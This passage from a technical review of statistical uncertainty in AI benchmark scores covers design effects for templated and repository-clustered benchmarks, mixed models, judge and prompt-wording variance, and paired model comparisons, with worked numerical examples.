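This factor is zero when k = N, because no items are left out. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random subset of 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the standard deviation is about 5% smaller than under 1/√k scaling. For a subset of 250 tasks, it would be 29% smaller.

As in the analysis by Abadie and colleagues, the correction applies only to claims about the pool itself, and all of Qiu's coverage figures concern such claims. The naive interval would have worse coverage for generalised accuracy, including in the first row.

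Benchmarks with templates involve two stages of drawing, first templates and then variants. Suppose the evaluator draws G of the T available templates and m of the M variants of each. Within one difficulty level, the variance of the score is

Var(s̄) = (1 − G/T) σ_b²/G + (1 − m/M) σ_w²/(Gm) + σ_a²/(Gm)

where σ_b² is the variance between templates, σ_w² the variance between variants of the same template, and σ_a² the chance variation that remains after averaging the attempts. With several levels, the evaluator multiplies each level's variance by the square of its share of the score and adds the results. Qiu took this formula from survey-sampling textbooks and tested how well it predicts the spread of real evaluation scores.

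Qiu estimated the variances from a pilot study of 15 of the original questions, then measured the actual standard deviations on the remaining 85, repeating this for 20 random splits. The measured standard deviations for 50, 20 and 10 templates were 1.51, 2.45 and 3.52 times the one for 100 templates. The two-stage formula predicted 1.50, 2.45 and 3.49. The textbook rule, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), predicted 1.32, 1.99 and 2.77, which is 13% to 21% too low.

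Nearly all of the textbook rule's error comes from the design with 100 templates. That design draws 40 of the 85 main templates, 30 of the 85 P1 templates and 30 of the 40 P2 templates, which removes about half of the variance between templates. The design with ten templates uses up very little of the pool and loses only about 5%. Set the variance of one problem's score at 1, with 0.74 between templates and 0.26 within them. Leaving out the minor correction for variants, 100 times the variance of the average is:

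| Design | Unlimited templates | Qiu's pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.74 + 0.26 = 1.00 | 0.48 × 0.74 + 0.26 = 0.62 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 × 0.74 + 0.26 = 7.66 | 0.95 × 10 × 0.74 + 0.26 = 7.29 |

The ratio of standard deviations is √7.66 = 2.8 with unlimited templates and √(7.29/0.62) = 3.4 with Qiu's pool. The textbook rule is therefore nearly accurate for the spread of the ten-template design but overstates the spread of the comparison design.

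### Repositories in SWE-bench Verified

Qiu's second experiment used only the public results of 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each of which had solved between 10% and 90% of the 500 tasks. To build each simulated benchmark of 40 tasks, Qiu chose repositories at random from those with enough tasks and drew the same number of tasks from each. Qiu then compared these benchmarks with sets of 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500.

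Concentrating the tasks had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench than on GSM-Symbolic. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Qiu calculates that those 40 concentrated tasks are equivalent to about 26 random ones. The median ρ was only 0.034, and half of the submissions had values between 0.024 and 0.049.

The repositories also differ greatly in size. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, while the five smallest repositories together supply about 8%. Uneven sizes make the finite-pool terms especially important. Using ten randomly chosen submissions as the pilot, Qiu predicted the median ratio for the other 119:

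| Repositories × tasks | Textbook rule | Two-stage formula without finite-pool terms | Full two-stage formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The score varies slightly less when the 40 tasks come from eight repositories, five from each, than when they are drawn at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so a draw of eight leaves out two, and the formula multiplies the variance between repositories by 1 − 8/10. In random draws, each repository's share of the 40 tasks varies. Only Django, SymPy and Sphinx have enough tasks to supply all 40 alone, and a draw from Sphinx takes 40 of its 44.

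The textbook rule is fairly accurate with two or four repositories, probably because two errors offset each other. It ignores the finite pool, which makes its prediction too high. It also uses a ρ that describes a benchmark dominated by Django, whereas these designs are as likely to select a small repository as a large one. Repositories therefore matter more than the rule assumes, which makes its prediction too low.

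Much of the repository effect reflects differences in task difficulty. Qiu divided the tasks into three equal groups by how many of the other submissions solved them. After removing differences between these groups, the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012. With 20 tasks per repository, this would lower the textbook ratio from 1.28 to 1.11.

Difficulty also explains most of the bias in these designs. Giving small repositories the same chance of selection as Django made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting the easy, medium and hard tasks to match their shares of the full benchmark removed most of this bias. It also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design, compared with 7.1 points for random tasks without reweighting. Reweighting requires results from earlier systems to classify the tasks by difficulty.

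### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

A benchmark with few sources contains little information about how much sources differ. In the GSM-Symbolic design with ten templates, each difficulty level has only three or four to resample, and the template bootstrap has a coverage of just 0.85. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling repositories gives a coverage of 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four and 0.53 with two. With one repository, the interval has no width and the coverage is zero.

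The evaluator can take ρ from earlier results, either a pilot or other systems' scores, and multiply the naive standard error of the new scores by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates with ten variants each, this factor is 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2. This method gave coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and between 0.94 and 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository.

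The textbook rule is appropriate here, even though it failed to predict the ratios, because both it and the naive standard error assume an unlimited supply of problems. Multiplying the naive standard error by the measured ratio of 3.5 would give 12 points, which is far too wide, because that ratio compares the ten-template design with a design whose spread the finite pool has already reduced.

A team that borrows ρ assumes that earlier results apply to its new system, instead of estimating ρ from a few sources. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of submissions. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, those values give widening factors of 1.06 and 1.55, whereas Qiu's pilot value of 0.037 gives 1.31. Qiu suggests that a team plan with the pilot value and then estimate its own system's ρ from the results, which would have to cover more than one or two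 repositories. Qiu could calculate each submission's ρ accurately because every submission had attempted all 500 tasks.

### Planning for a 4-point target

Suppose a team can run at most 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants the standard deviation of an AI model's score to be at most 4 points. Qiu's published figures imply a variance of about 1,095 squared points for one problem's score at a given difficulty level. With ρ = 0.74, about 810 of this comes from differences between templates and 285 from differences within them.

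For 50 templates with two variants each, the draw leaves about 74% of the variance between templates after the finite-pool correction. (That this equals ρ is a coincidence.) The variance of the score is therefore roughly

0.74 × 810/50 + 285/100 = 12.0 + 2.9 = 14.9

and its square root is 3.9 points, just within the target. Leaving out the correction gives the standard deviation for a claim about a very large population of templates:

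| Templates × variants | Predicted for the pool (points) | Measured on held-out questions (points) | Approximate value for a very large population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

Qiu recommends 50 templates, the most concentrated of the four designs that meets the target. If the team wants to make a claim about generalised accuracy, 50 templates would miss the target and it would need about 62. With only 20 templates, doubling the variants per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

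The pilot itself must include enough sources. With six original questions in the pilot, 90% of the predictions for the ten-template design had errors between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between −11% and +16%, and 24 questions hardly improved it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they plan trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. In simulations, *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015) found that pilots are usually too small to estimate the intraclass correlation precisely, and that the main trials planned from them tend to be too small. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average pilot has just eight clusters.

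The number of attempts a pilot needs is another obstacle. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 attempts, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan. Such a pilot is worthwhile only if the team reuses its ρ, for example to test many versions of an AI model during training. Teams can avoid these extra attempts by using existing results. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier submissions predicted the typical ratio for two repositories almost as well as results from ten. In *Is a pilot study useful to determine the size of a cluster randomised trial?*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues similarly advise trial planners to combine a pilot's estimate with earlier findings for similar outcomes.

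### A good fit without shared sources

Qiu used a third dataset, MATH-500, to test whether a successful prediction proves that shared sources cause the extra variation. Its 500 competition mathematics problems have no source labels. Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level and treated each as if it were a source.

When each draw consisted of all the problems from 12 of these groups, the pilot's ρ of 0.40 predicted a standard-deviation ratio of 3.14, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the naive interval raised its coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. These results closely resemble those for GSM-Symbolic, although the problems in a group do not share a template.

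The scores varied because the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw, and draws with more easy groups gave higher scores. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, the naive interval had a coverage of 0.99. The design-effect formula fits whenever a grouping accounts for part of the variance, whether the items in each group share a source or only a level of difficulty.

The wider interval is still correct if an evaluator's mix of problems varies. But the evaluator can eliminate that variation at no extra cost by fixing the number of problems from each subject and level. Variation between templates remains, and reducing it requires more templates. Qiu therefore recommends fixing the mix first and then estimating ρ for the sources that can still change between draws. If an evaluator already balances SWE-bench Verified tasks by difficulty, a ρ of 0.034 for repositories would overstate the effect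 of shared code.

### Sixteen attempts and a leak between splits

Some evaluations report pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, its standard deviation still depended on the number of templates, rising from 2.31 points with 100 templates to 5.67 with 10. But the widened interval had coverage of only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10.

The pilot could not estimate ρ reliably for this measure. The median estimate was 0.28, and estimates from different splits ranged from zero to 0.61. An estimate of zero does not widen the interval. With exactly 16 attempts, each problem gives a single 0 or 1 for pass@16, which cannot show whether two variants differ in difficulty or the AI model was lucky on one of them. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82. Qiu did not derive a two-stage formula for pass@16, so design effects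 missing from the textbook rule may also contribute to the shortfall in coverage. Qiu advises evaluators to mark such intervals as uncalibrated.

An error in Qiu's first analysis had made the pass@16 results look better. The analysis separated pilot and held-out templates within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both sets, but a main template and a P1 template can come from the same GSM8K question. Of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot, at least 28 also appeared in the held-out data as templates at another difficulty level.

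Qiu then split the data by original question and repeated the analysis. The pass@1 results, which use the average success rate, hardly changed. For pass@16, the median ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and coverage with ten templates fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the new pilot also had fewer distinct questions, and a clean pilot with 24 questions again gave a ρ of 0.42. Tests of predictions on benchmarks made by modifying older questions should keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split.

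### Carrying ρ to another benchmark or AI model

On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu predicted results on new questions, but only for one AI model with 1.5 billion parameters and one set of sampling settings. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted results for new submissions on the same 500 tasks. Many submissions share a base model or agent software, so they are probably easier to predict from one another than unrelated systems would be. Neither of these two main experiments estimated ρ on one AI model and used it to plan the evaluation of a clearly different one.

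*DiagnosticIQ* reports values of ρ that range only from 0.872 to 0.914 across 30 AI models. If those values are really reliabilities of rule averages, ρ for single questions varies more, from 0.13 to 0.19, and the standard-error ratio ranges from 2.6 to 3.1. That difference is modest for planning, which gives some support for reusing ρ, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

The SWE-bench estimates may also become outdated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed had flawed tests or descriptions, and that every frontier model tested had some of the tasks or solutions in its training data. If a model has memorised solutions from some repositories better than from others, its ρ reflects this as well as differences in coding ability. That ρ could then be wrong for a benchmark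 with unseen code, even if its repositories are similar in size and difficulty.

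## Mixed models fitted to real evaluation results

Qiu's design effect summarises all the dependence in a benchmark as one number, whereas a mixed model can separate that dependence by source, such as questions, tasks, prompt wordings and judges. Several groups have fitted such models to real evaluation results. Some of their intervals are much wider than the naive ones, some almost identical and some much narrower. The differences come mostly from which random effects a model includes and which population its average describes.

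### Question difficulty across 22 AI models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a short multilingual version of MMLU. Their GLMM estimates a capability for each AI model and treats the difficulty of each question as a random effect. The benchmark GLMM described earlier has the same two parts once its cluster effect is dropped:

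g(π_im) = β_m + v_i

Keller and colleagues compared their GLMM with two estimates that need no regression. The first is the simple average, whose standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. The second also uses repeated attempts at each question to separate differences between questions from chance variation.

The three methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but their intervals differed in width. The simple average had the widest, followed by the estimate from repeated attempts and then the GLMM. NIST describes the simple average's intervals as valid for generalised accuracy, so they do not understate the uncertainty here. The GLMM gives a more precise estimate but requires more assumptions.

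Assuming a shape for the distribution of difficulty can account for part of that precision. Suppose difficulty is normal on the probit scale with a standard deviation of 3, average accuracy is 50%, and there are enough attempts to measure the difficulty of all 200 questions exactly. Averaging the solve rates gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Estimating the mean difficulty and converting it to an accuracy gives 2.7 percentage points. The second method is more precise because it uses how hard each question is, while the first mostly uses whether the AI model can solve it.

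Assuming that difficulty is normally distributed can also bias the accuracy estimate. Suppose 90% of the questions have a solve rate of 84%, and the other 10% have faulty answer keys, so responses to them are almost never marked correct. The true average is 76%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance of difficulty implies an average of 65%. Comparing the GLMM's estimated accuracy with the plain average is therefore a simple check of fit. The two estimates are similar on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that no misfit this large occurred there.

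Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models, according to the estimated difficulties. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate. Either way, an evaluator who balanced the questions by these labels would remove little of the variation in difficulty between questions.

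The GLMM also distinguishes between tasks with similar average scores. A group of the AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about the validity of logical arguments. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. Suppose each task has 250 questions, and differences between questions make up 80% of the variance on the table task and 40% on the logic task. With one attempt per question, both scores have a standard error of 2.4 points. With ten attempts, it falls to 2.2 points on the table task and 1.6 on the logic task, so extra attempts are a much better use of money on the logic task.

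### HiBayES and missing passage effects

The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own software for hierarchical models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, demonstrate it in three cases. The first uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. For domain j, with n_j items,

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = d_j, with d_j ~ N(μ, σ_d²)

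The second case adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. Each benchmark's effect varies around its domain's effect, which varies around the AI model's effect.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional error bars are too narrow, but their plots compare 95% intervals from the hierarchical model with bars of a single standard error. Extending the conventional bars to 1.96 standard errors removes almost all of the difference:

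| Results | Items | Hierarchical 95% interval | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 1,257 | 44–49% | 44–50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 6,768 | 83–85% | 83–85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DS-1000 (coding) | 1,000 | 34–40% | 34–40% |
| GPT-4o, DS-1000 (coding) | 1,000 | 47–53% | 47–53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoolQ (reading) | 3,270 | 75–78% | 75–78% |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ (reading) | 3,270 | 80–83% | 80–83% |

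The equations predict this agreement because the binomial distribution treats items within a benchmark as independent, and neither equation has an effect for items or passages. One of the reading benchmarks is RACE-H, where Miller found that shared passages make the naive standard error about 10% too small. A hierarchical model without a passage effect underestimates the standard error in the same way.

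The overall score does change. The average over all 8,025 items is 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate is lower, midway between the coding and reasoning scores, and its interval spans both. It gives the two domains equal weight and treats them as draws from a population of domains, so it is better understood as an estimate of a different quantity, although Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction of an overestimate.

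Two domains provide very little information about such a population, so the prior strongly affects the estimate of σ_d. This prior is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives values above 0.3 a probability of about 0.3%, but the two domains lie 0.89 on either side of their midpoint on the logit scale. By a rough calculation, the resulting estimate of σ_d is about 0.35. The domain scores barely change, since each is based on more than a thousand items, but the overall interval is much narrower than it would be under a prior that gave more probability to large differences between domains.

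### Repeated attempts at agent tasks

The third case has clustering that the binomial model cannot describe. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Each AI model usually had ten attempts at a task for each setting of its reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. They fitted

correct ~ Binomial(K, θ)

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

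logit(p) = AI model + difficulty level + effect of reasoning effort + task

where K is the number of attempts. The success rate θ is drawn separately for each combination of AI model, task and effort setting. Two attempts in the same combination have an intraclass correlation of 1/(1 + φ), in addition to any correlation from the task effect.

This beta-binomial model did better than a binomial one by WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. Both versions already had a task effect shared by all the AI models, so the improvement suggests that tasks also differ in how well they suit particular AI models or effort settings, a pattern similar to the model-by-cluster effects in testlet models. Buran and Čadek likewise found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that a beta-binomial extension markedly improved the fit of a Rasch model on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition)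 and Toolathlon (a benchmark for agents that use software tools).

The evidence for an effect of reasoning effort is less clear. Luettgau and colleagues compared the beta-binomial model with a binomial null model that had no effort term, so the two models differed in two ways. The binomial model with an effort term does not resolve this, because it treats ten very similar attempts as independent and so makes chance differences between settings look like real effects. Comparing the beta-binomial model with and without the effort term would test the effect directly. The estimated effects were positive at every difficulty level for o3-mini, and at all but the hardest for o1.

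*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares four methods on the same kinds of cases: naive intervals, a bootstrap of items, a bootstrap of clusters and hierarchical Bayesian models. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates of performance. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. In the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

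This stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it is weaker evidence than coverage. A prior that pulled every estimated effect three quarters of the way to zero would also make the estimates four times more stable, but it would make a true effect of 8 points look like 2. The finding of bias is also hard to confirm, because the true score on a real benchmark is unknown, and two methods that weight domains differently will disagree even if each correctly estimates its own target.

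### Prompt wordings and judges

Messing includes sources of variation that the other models leave out. For one AI model at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are), the main parts of the equation are

y_ipk = μ + v_i + w_p + b_ip + e_ipk

where y_ipk is the score on item i under wording p in repetition k, v_i, w_p and b_ip are the same item and wording effects as before, and e_ipk is the remaining variation. This is a linear mixed model, so the variance components go straight into the variance of the average. For n items, P wordings and K repetitions,

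Var(ȳ) = σ_v²/n + σ_w²/P + σ_b²/(nP) + σ_e²/(nPK)

Messing's full version adds interactions with temperature and with the judge, an AI model that marks the answers.

The wording term is the only one not divided by n, so as a benchmark grows, the naive interval narrows around the AI model's accuracy under one wording and its coverage gets worse. In the earlier example of 70% accuracy and a one-point wording effect, the naive 95% interval contains the accuracy over all reasonable wordings 89% of the time with 1,000 items, 59% with 10,000 and 22% with 100,000.

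Messing's safety experiment shows which sources matter in practice. It used 141 responses by four AI models to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three AI judges classified each response as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The judges rated 94% of the responses safe.

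Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5% of the variance. The largest share, 44%, came from the interaction between items and judges, because the judges agreed fairly well on the overall safety rate but disagreed about particular responses. According to Messing, using only one judge would raise the variance of the safety rate by 106%, which makes the standard error 44% larger. Doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 39%. The reduction would be 50% if every term were inversely proportional to the number of items, so about 23% of the variance does not depend on that number. The full design has a standard error of 1.4 points, and adding items could not reduce it below about 0.7 points.

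The naive standard error was 43% too small in this experiment. Coverage was 80% for the naive interval and 93% for Messing's. On a third dataset, where judges rated political texts on a five-point scale, coverage was 49% for the naive interval and 93% for Messing's.

On MMLU, Messing reports that the naive standard error is 57% too small. An error of that size for one AI model's accuracy would give the naive interval a coverage of about 60%. Its measured coverage for each AI model's average was 93%, which corresponds to a standard error only about 8% too small. Messing attributes the good coverage to small wording effects on two of the three AI models tested. The wider interval, based on the larger standard error, also allows for the choice of AI model, which matters only for claims about AI models in general. The 57% figure is therefore not a suitable correction for an ordinary MMLU score.

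Messing estimates the variance components from a small pilot. As few as 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions (450 calls in total) can be enough to identify the main source of error. However, three wordings are too few to measure σ_w² precisely, and the resulting intervals can cover the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, restores coverage to about 95%.

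A logit GLMM of the same safety data puts the item-by-judge interaction's share at 87%, compared with 44% in the linear model. The figures differ because the logit model works in log-odds, and near a 94% safety rate, small differences in probability correspond to large differences in log-odds: going from 99% to 99.9% safe adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.9 points to the rate. The linear shares are the relevant ones for the error bar on this safety rate, but neither set of shares would apply to a benchmark with a different rate. UK AISI also proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for AI judges, so that an evaluator can measure a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, while using it to score AI models.

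### Clusters inferred from the text of the prompts

All these models need labels that say which results belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. Their method computes a text embedding for each prompt and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a number of clusters G from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
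2. Divide the prompts into G clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Give each cluster one success rate π_c, with all rates equally likely beforehand, and draw it from its distribution given the results.
4. Average the G rates, and weight the outcome by how well G clusters explain the results.

In the notation used here, the model is

x_i ~ Binomial(K, π_c) for every prompt i in cluster c

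p̄ = (1/G) Σ_c π_c

where x_i is the number of successes in K attempts. The embeddings determine which prompts group together, while the results help to determine how many groups there are.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested it on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in AI models. The sets have 36 to 64 prompts, and two small AI models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each set 25 times. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of inferred clusters. The prior alone would give a ratio of about 2, so the results raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

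One would expect fewer independent samples to give wider intervals. In the published figures, all 16 intervals from the method (two AI models, four attacks and two kinds of embedding) are narrower than the naive ones. With the main embedding, three of the attacks gave these success rates:

| Attack | AI model | Naive estimate (95% interval) | Estimate with inferred clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting terminal control codes | Mamba | 31% (22–40) | 26% (24–28) |
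| Eliciting terminal control codes | Pythia | 21% (13–28) | 24% (24–24) |
| Asking for endless repetition | Mamba | 59% (54–65) | 58% (56–60) |
| Asking for endless repetition | Pythia | 70% (65–75) | 67% (64–69) |
| Hiding instructions in a translation task | Mamba | 41% (36–46) | 43% (39–46) |
| Hiding instructions in a translation task | Pythia | 40% (35–45) | 42% (41–43) |

The reason is that p̄ is the average over the clusters present. The interval allows for uncertainty about each cluster's success rate and about the number of clusters, but not for the possibility that another set of attacks would have contained other clusters. As in the earlier analysis of how clusters are sampled, the variance between clusters, τ², adds nothing to the variance of the estimate when the claim covers only the clusters present, but adds τ²/G when they are a sample from a large population. The naive interval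 includes τ² but divides it by the number of prompts instead of G, because it treats every prompt as a separate draw.

Suppose there are 60 prompts in ten clusters of six, with 25 attempts at each prompt. The average success rate is 30%, the clusters' rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, and prompts in the same cluster have the same rate. The same results then support three intervals:

| Target and assumption | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
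|---|---|---|
| These ten clusters only | 0.8 | 28.5–31.5% |
| A population of prompts, assuming 60 independent draws | 4.6 | 21–39% |
| A population of clusters, with ten independent draws | 11.1 | 8–52% |

The naive interval is six times too wide for the average over these ten kinds of attack and less than half as wide as it should be for attacks in general. Knowing that the prompts form ten clusters is therefore not enough to decide whether to widen the interval. An evaluator can use the first row to judge how an AI model responds to a fixed list of known attacks, but needs the third row for attacks not yet in Garak, and the third row is reliable only if new kinds of attack resemble the old ones.

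Some of the published intervals seem too narrow even for the first target. As a baseline, Llewellyn and colleagues fitted a version of the model that puts all the prompts in one cluster. The baseline's interval for the first attack on Mamba runs from 31% to 31%, but with 58 prompts and 25 attempts at each, the stated model should give about 29% to 33%.

Giving clusters equal weight also changes the estimates. On the first attack, Mamba's naive success rate is 10 points higher than Pythia's. With inferred clusters the gap is only 2 points, and with hand-labelled clusters Mamba's rate is 3 points lower than Pythia's. The comparison depends on how the prompts are clustered, because a cluster with many near-identical prompts dominates the naive rate but counts only once in p̄.

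The method predicts results well. When Llewellyn and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts at a time, clustering reduced the average prediction error by between 4% and 73%. They used the hand-made labels to spread each cluster across the training and test sets, so the test covers new prompts of familiar kinds but not new kinds of attack. The result is good evidence that similar prompts have similar success rates on these attacks.

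The evidence for other benchmarks is weaker. Llewellyn and colleagues used the Hopkins statistic to measure how strongly embeddings cluster in 15 sets of prompts, including GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. The statistic is near 0.5 for points spread evenly through a space and near 1 for tight clusters. They found values from 0.61 to 0.90, but text never fills an embedding space evenly, so independently written questions could also score above 0.5. Similar questions also need not have correlated results. Siska and colleagues found a link between similar meanings and similar results on only one of the four benchmarks they tested.

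The ratio of 1.3 to 5.6 also assumes that prompts in a cluster have exactly the same success rate and that repeated attempts have removed most of the chance variation. In the example with ten clusters, the ratio is 6, but with a single attempt at each prompt, ρ would be 0.58 and the design effect would be 1 + 5 × 0.58 = 3.9. An evaluator with one attempt per prompt should therefore use embeddings only to propose clusters, then estimate ρ from the results.

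### Choosing between a GLMM and a cluster-robust error bar

A GLMM often does little to improve the error bar on a single headline score. When clusters are equal in size, a linear mixed model gives the same standard error as the corrected cluster-robust formula, and the HiBayES intervals for single benchmarks match the naive ones. A GLMM is more useful when the evaluator wants to know something beyond the average.

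One such advantage is partial pooling. A mixed model estimates the solve rate of a template by combining the template's own results with the overall average. In a linear mixed model with m items per template, the template's own results have a weight of

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If an AI model solves all five variants of a template, the overall accuracy is 70% and ρ = 0.3, the weight on the template's raw rate is 0.68 and the estimate is about 90%. The raw rate of 100% would be a poor prediction for a sixth variant. The same pooling stabilises scores for subjects or languages with few items, and probably explains much of the hierarchical models' stability in the ICML workshop comparison.

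A GLMM can also show where to spend money on an evaluation. In Messing's experiment, disagreement between judges over particular items was the largest source of uncertainty in the safety rate. A cluster-robust standard error would have shown only how uncertain the rate was. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cuts the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the full set of wordings, judges and repetitions costs 120 times as much as the simplest design but reduces the error by only a further 3%.

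Cluster-robust methods require fewer assumptions because they do not specify how difficulty is distributed. This is an advantage on agent benchmarks, where agents tend to succeed at a given task nearly always or nearly never. D'Oro and colleagues also found heavily bimodal success rates on DigiWorld. The full bootstrap that had 95% coverage in their simulation did not assume that difficulty was normally distributed or need a prior for the variance between scenarios. The simulation is direct evidence about coverage, but they chose the simulated hierarchy themselves and had many scenarios to resample.

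They are also easy to add to an existing analysis. *What Proves You Wrong*, for example, kept its rating model and changed only the unit of resampling. This matters because many evaluators report no uncertainty. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported the performance of AI text classifiers, Anglin found that fewer than half gave a standard error or interval.

The cluster-robust approach fails when there are too few clusters, but a GLMM can still produce an interval by relying on its prior. How trustworthy that interval is depends on where the prior came from. A prior based on earlier results for similar templates or repositories adds information, as Qiu's borrowed values of ρ did. The HiBayES prior for differences between domains was not based on such results, and the two domains in the data differed far more than it allowed for.

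Neither a GLMM nor a cluster-robust standard error can correct for a source of dependence that the evaluator leaves out. The error bar can be too narrow if the GLMM has no passage effect or the standard error is clustered by the wrong label. An evaluator can sensibly start by deciding which clusters, wordings and judges the claim should generalise over, then calculate a cluster-robust error bar for the headline score if there are enough clusters. A GLMM is worth the extra assumptions when the evaluator also needs scores for small groups, a breakdown of the variance or a plan for the next evaluation. If the two methods give clearly different error bars for the same target, the evaluator should check for uneven clusters, an influential prior or a missing effect before publishing either.

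## Comparing and ranking models on the same items

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare AI models. When two models answer the same items, the difficulty they share cancels out, so the gap between their scores is more certain. Clustering can make the gap less certain, because a template that suits only one model shifts the gap in the same direction on every item made from that template.

### Shared difficulty cancels

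Let d_i be AI model A's score on item i minus AI model B's score on the same item. The average of these differences, d̄, is the gap between the two accuracies. For independent items its variance is

Var(d̄) = [ Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B) ] / n

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance between the two AI models' scores on the same items. Miller points out that the chance variation in the models' answers is independent, so this covariance comes entirely from their probabilities of solving each item. It is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both models.

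With 0/1 scores, d_i is 1 if only A solves the item, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. If b is the share of items that only A solves and c the share that only B solves, then

Var(d_i) = b + c − (b − c)²

Suppose model A solves 70% of 1,000 independent items and model B solves 67%. Both models solve 60% of the items, only A solves another 10%, and only B solves another 7%. The unpaired standard error is √((0.210 + 0.221)/1,000), or 2.08 points, so the 3-point gap is 1.4 standard errors and not significant. The paired standard error is √((0.17 − 0.0009)/1,000), or 1.30 points, so the same gap is 2.3 standard errors. Quinn McNemar's test for paired proportions, published in 1947, gives almost the same answer using only the 170 items on which the models disagree.

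If two models' scores have equal variance, pairing them by question reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 in which this variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. That is an arithmetic error. Each score has variance 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference falls by half, to 1/12. Miller estimates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, but the corrected figure is about 727.

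Repeated answers are especially useful after pairing, because random variation in the answers then makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Wang gives an example with 500 questions in which an unpaired bootstrap shows no meaningful difference between two models. Pairing the results puts the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raises it to 3.5.

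Pairing narrows the interval only for generalised accuracy, because item difficulty does not contribute to the error bar for benchmark accuracy.

### Clusters that favour one AI model

Let g_c be A's solve rate in cluster c minus B's. Two differences from the same cluster have a covariance equal to the variance of this gap between clusters:

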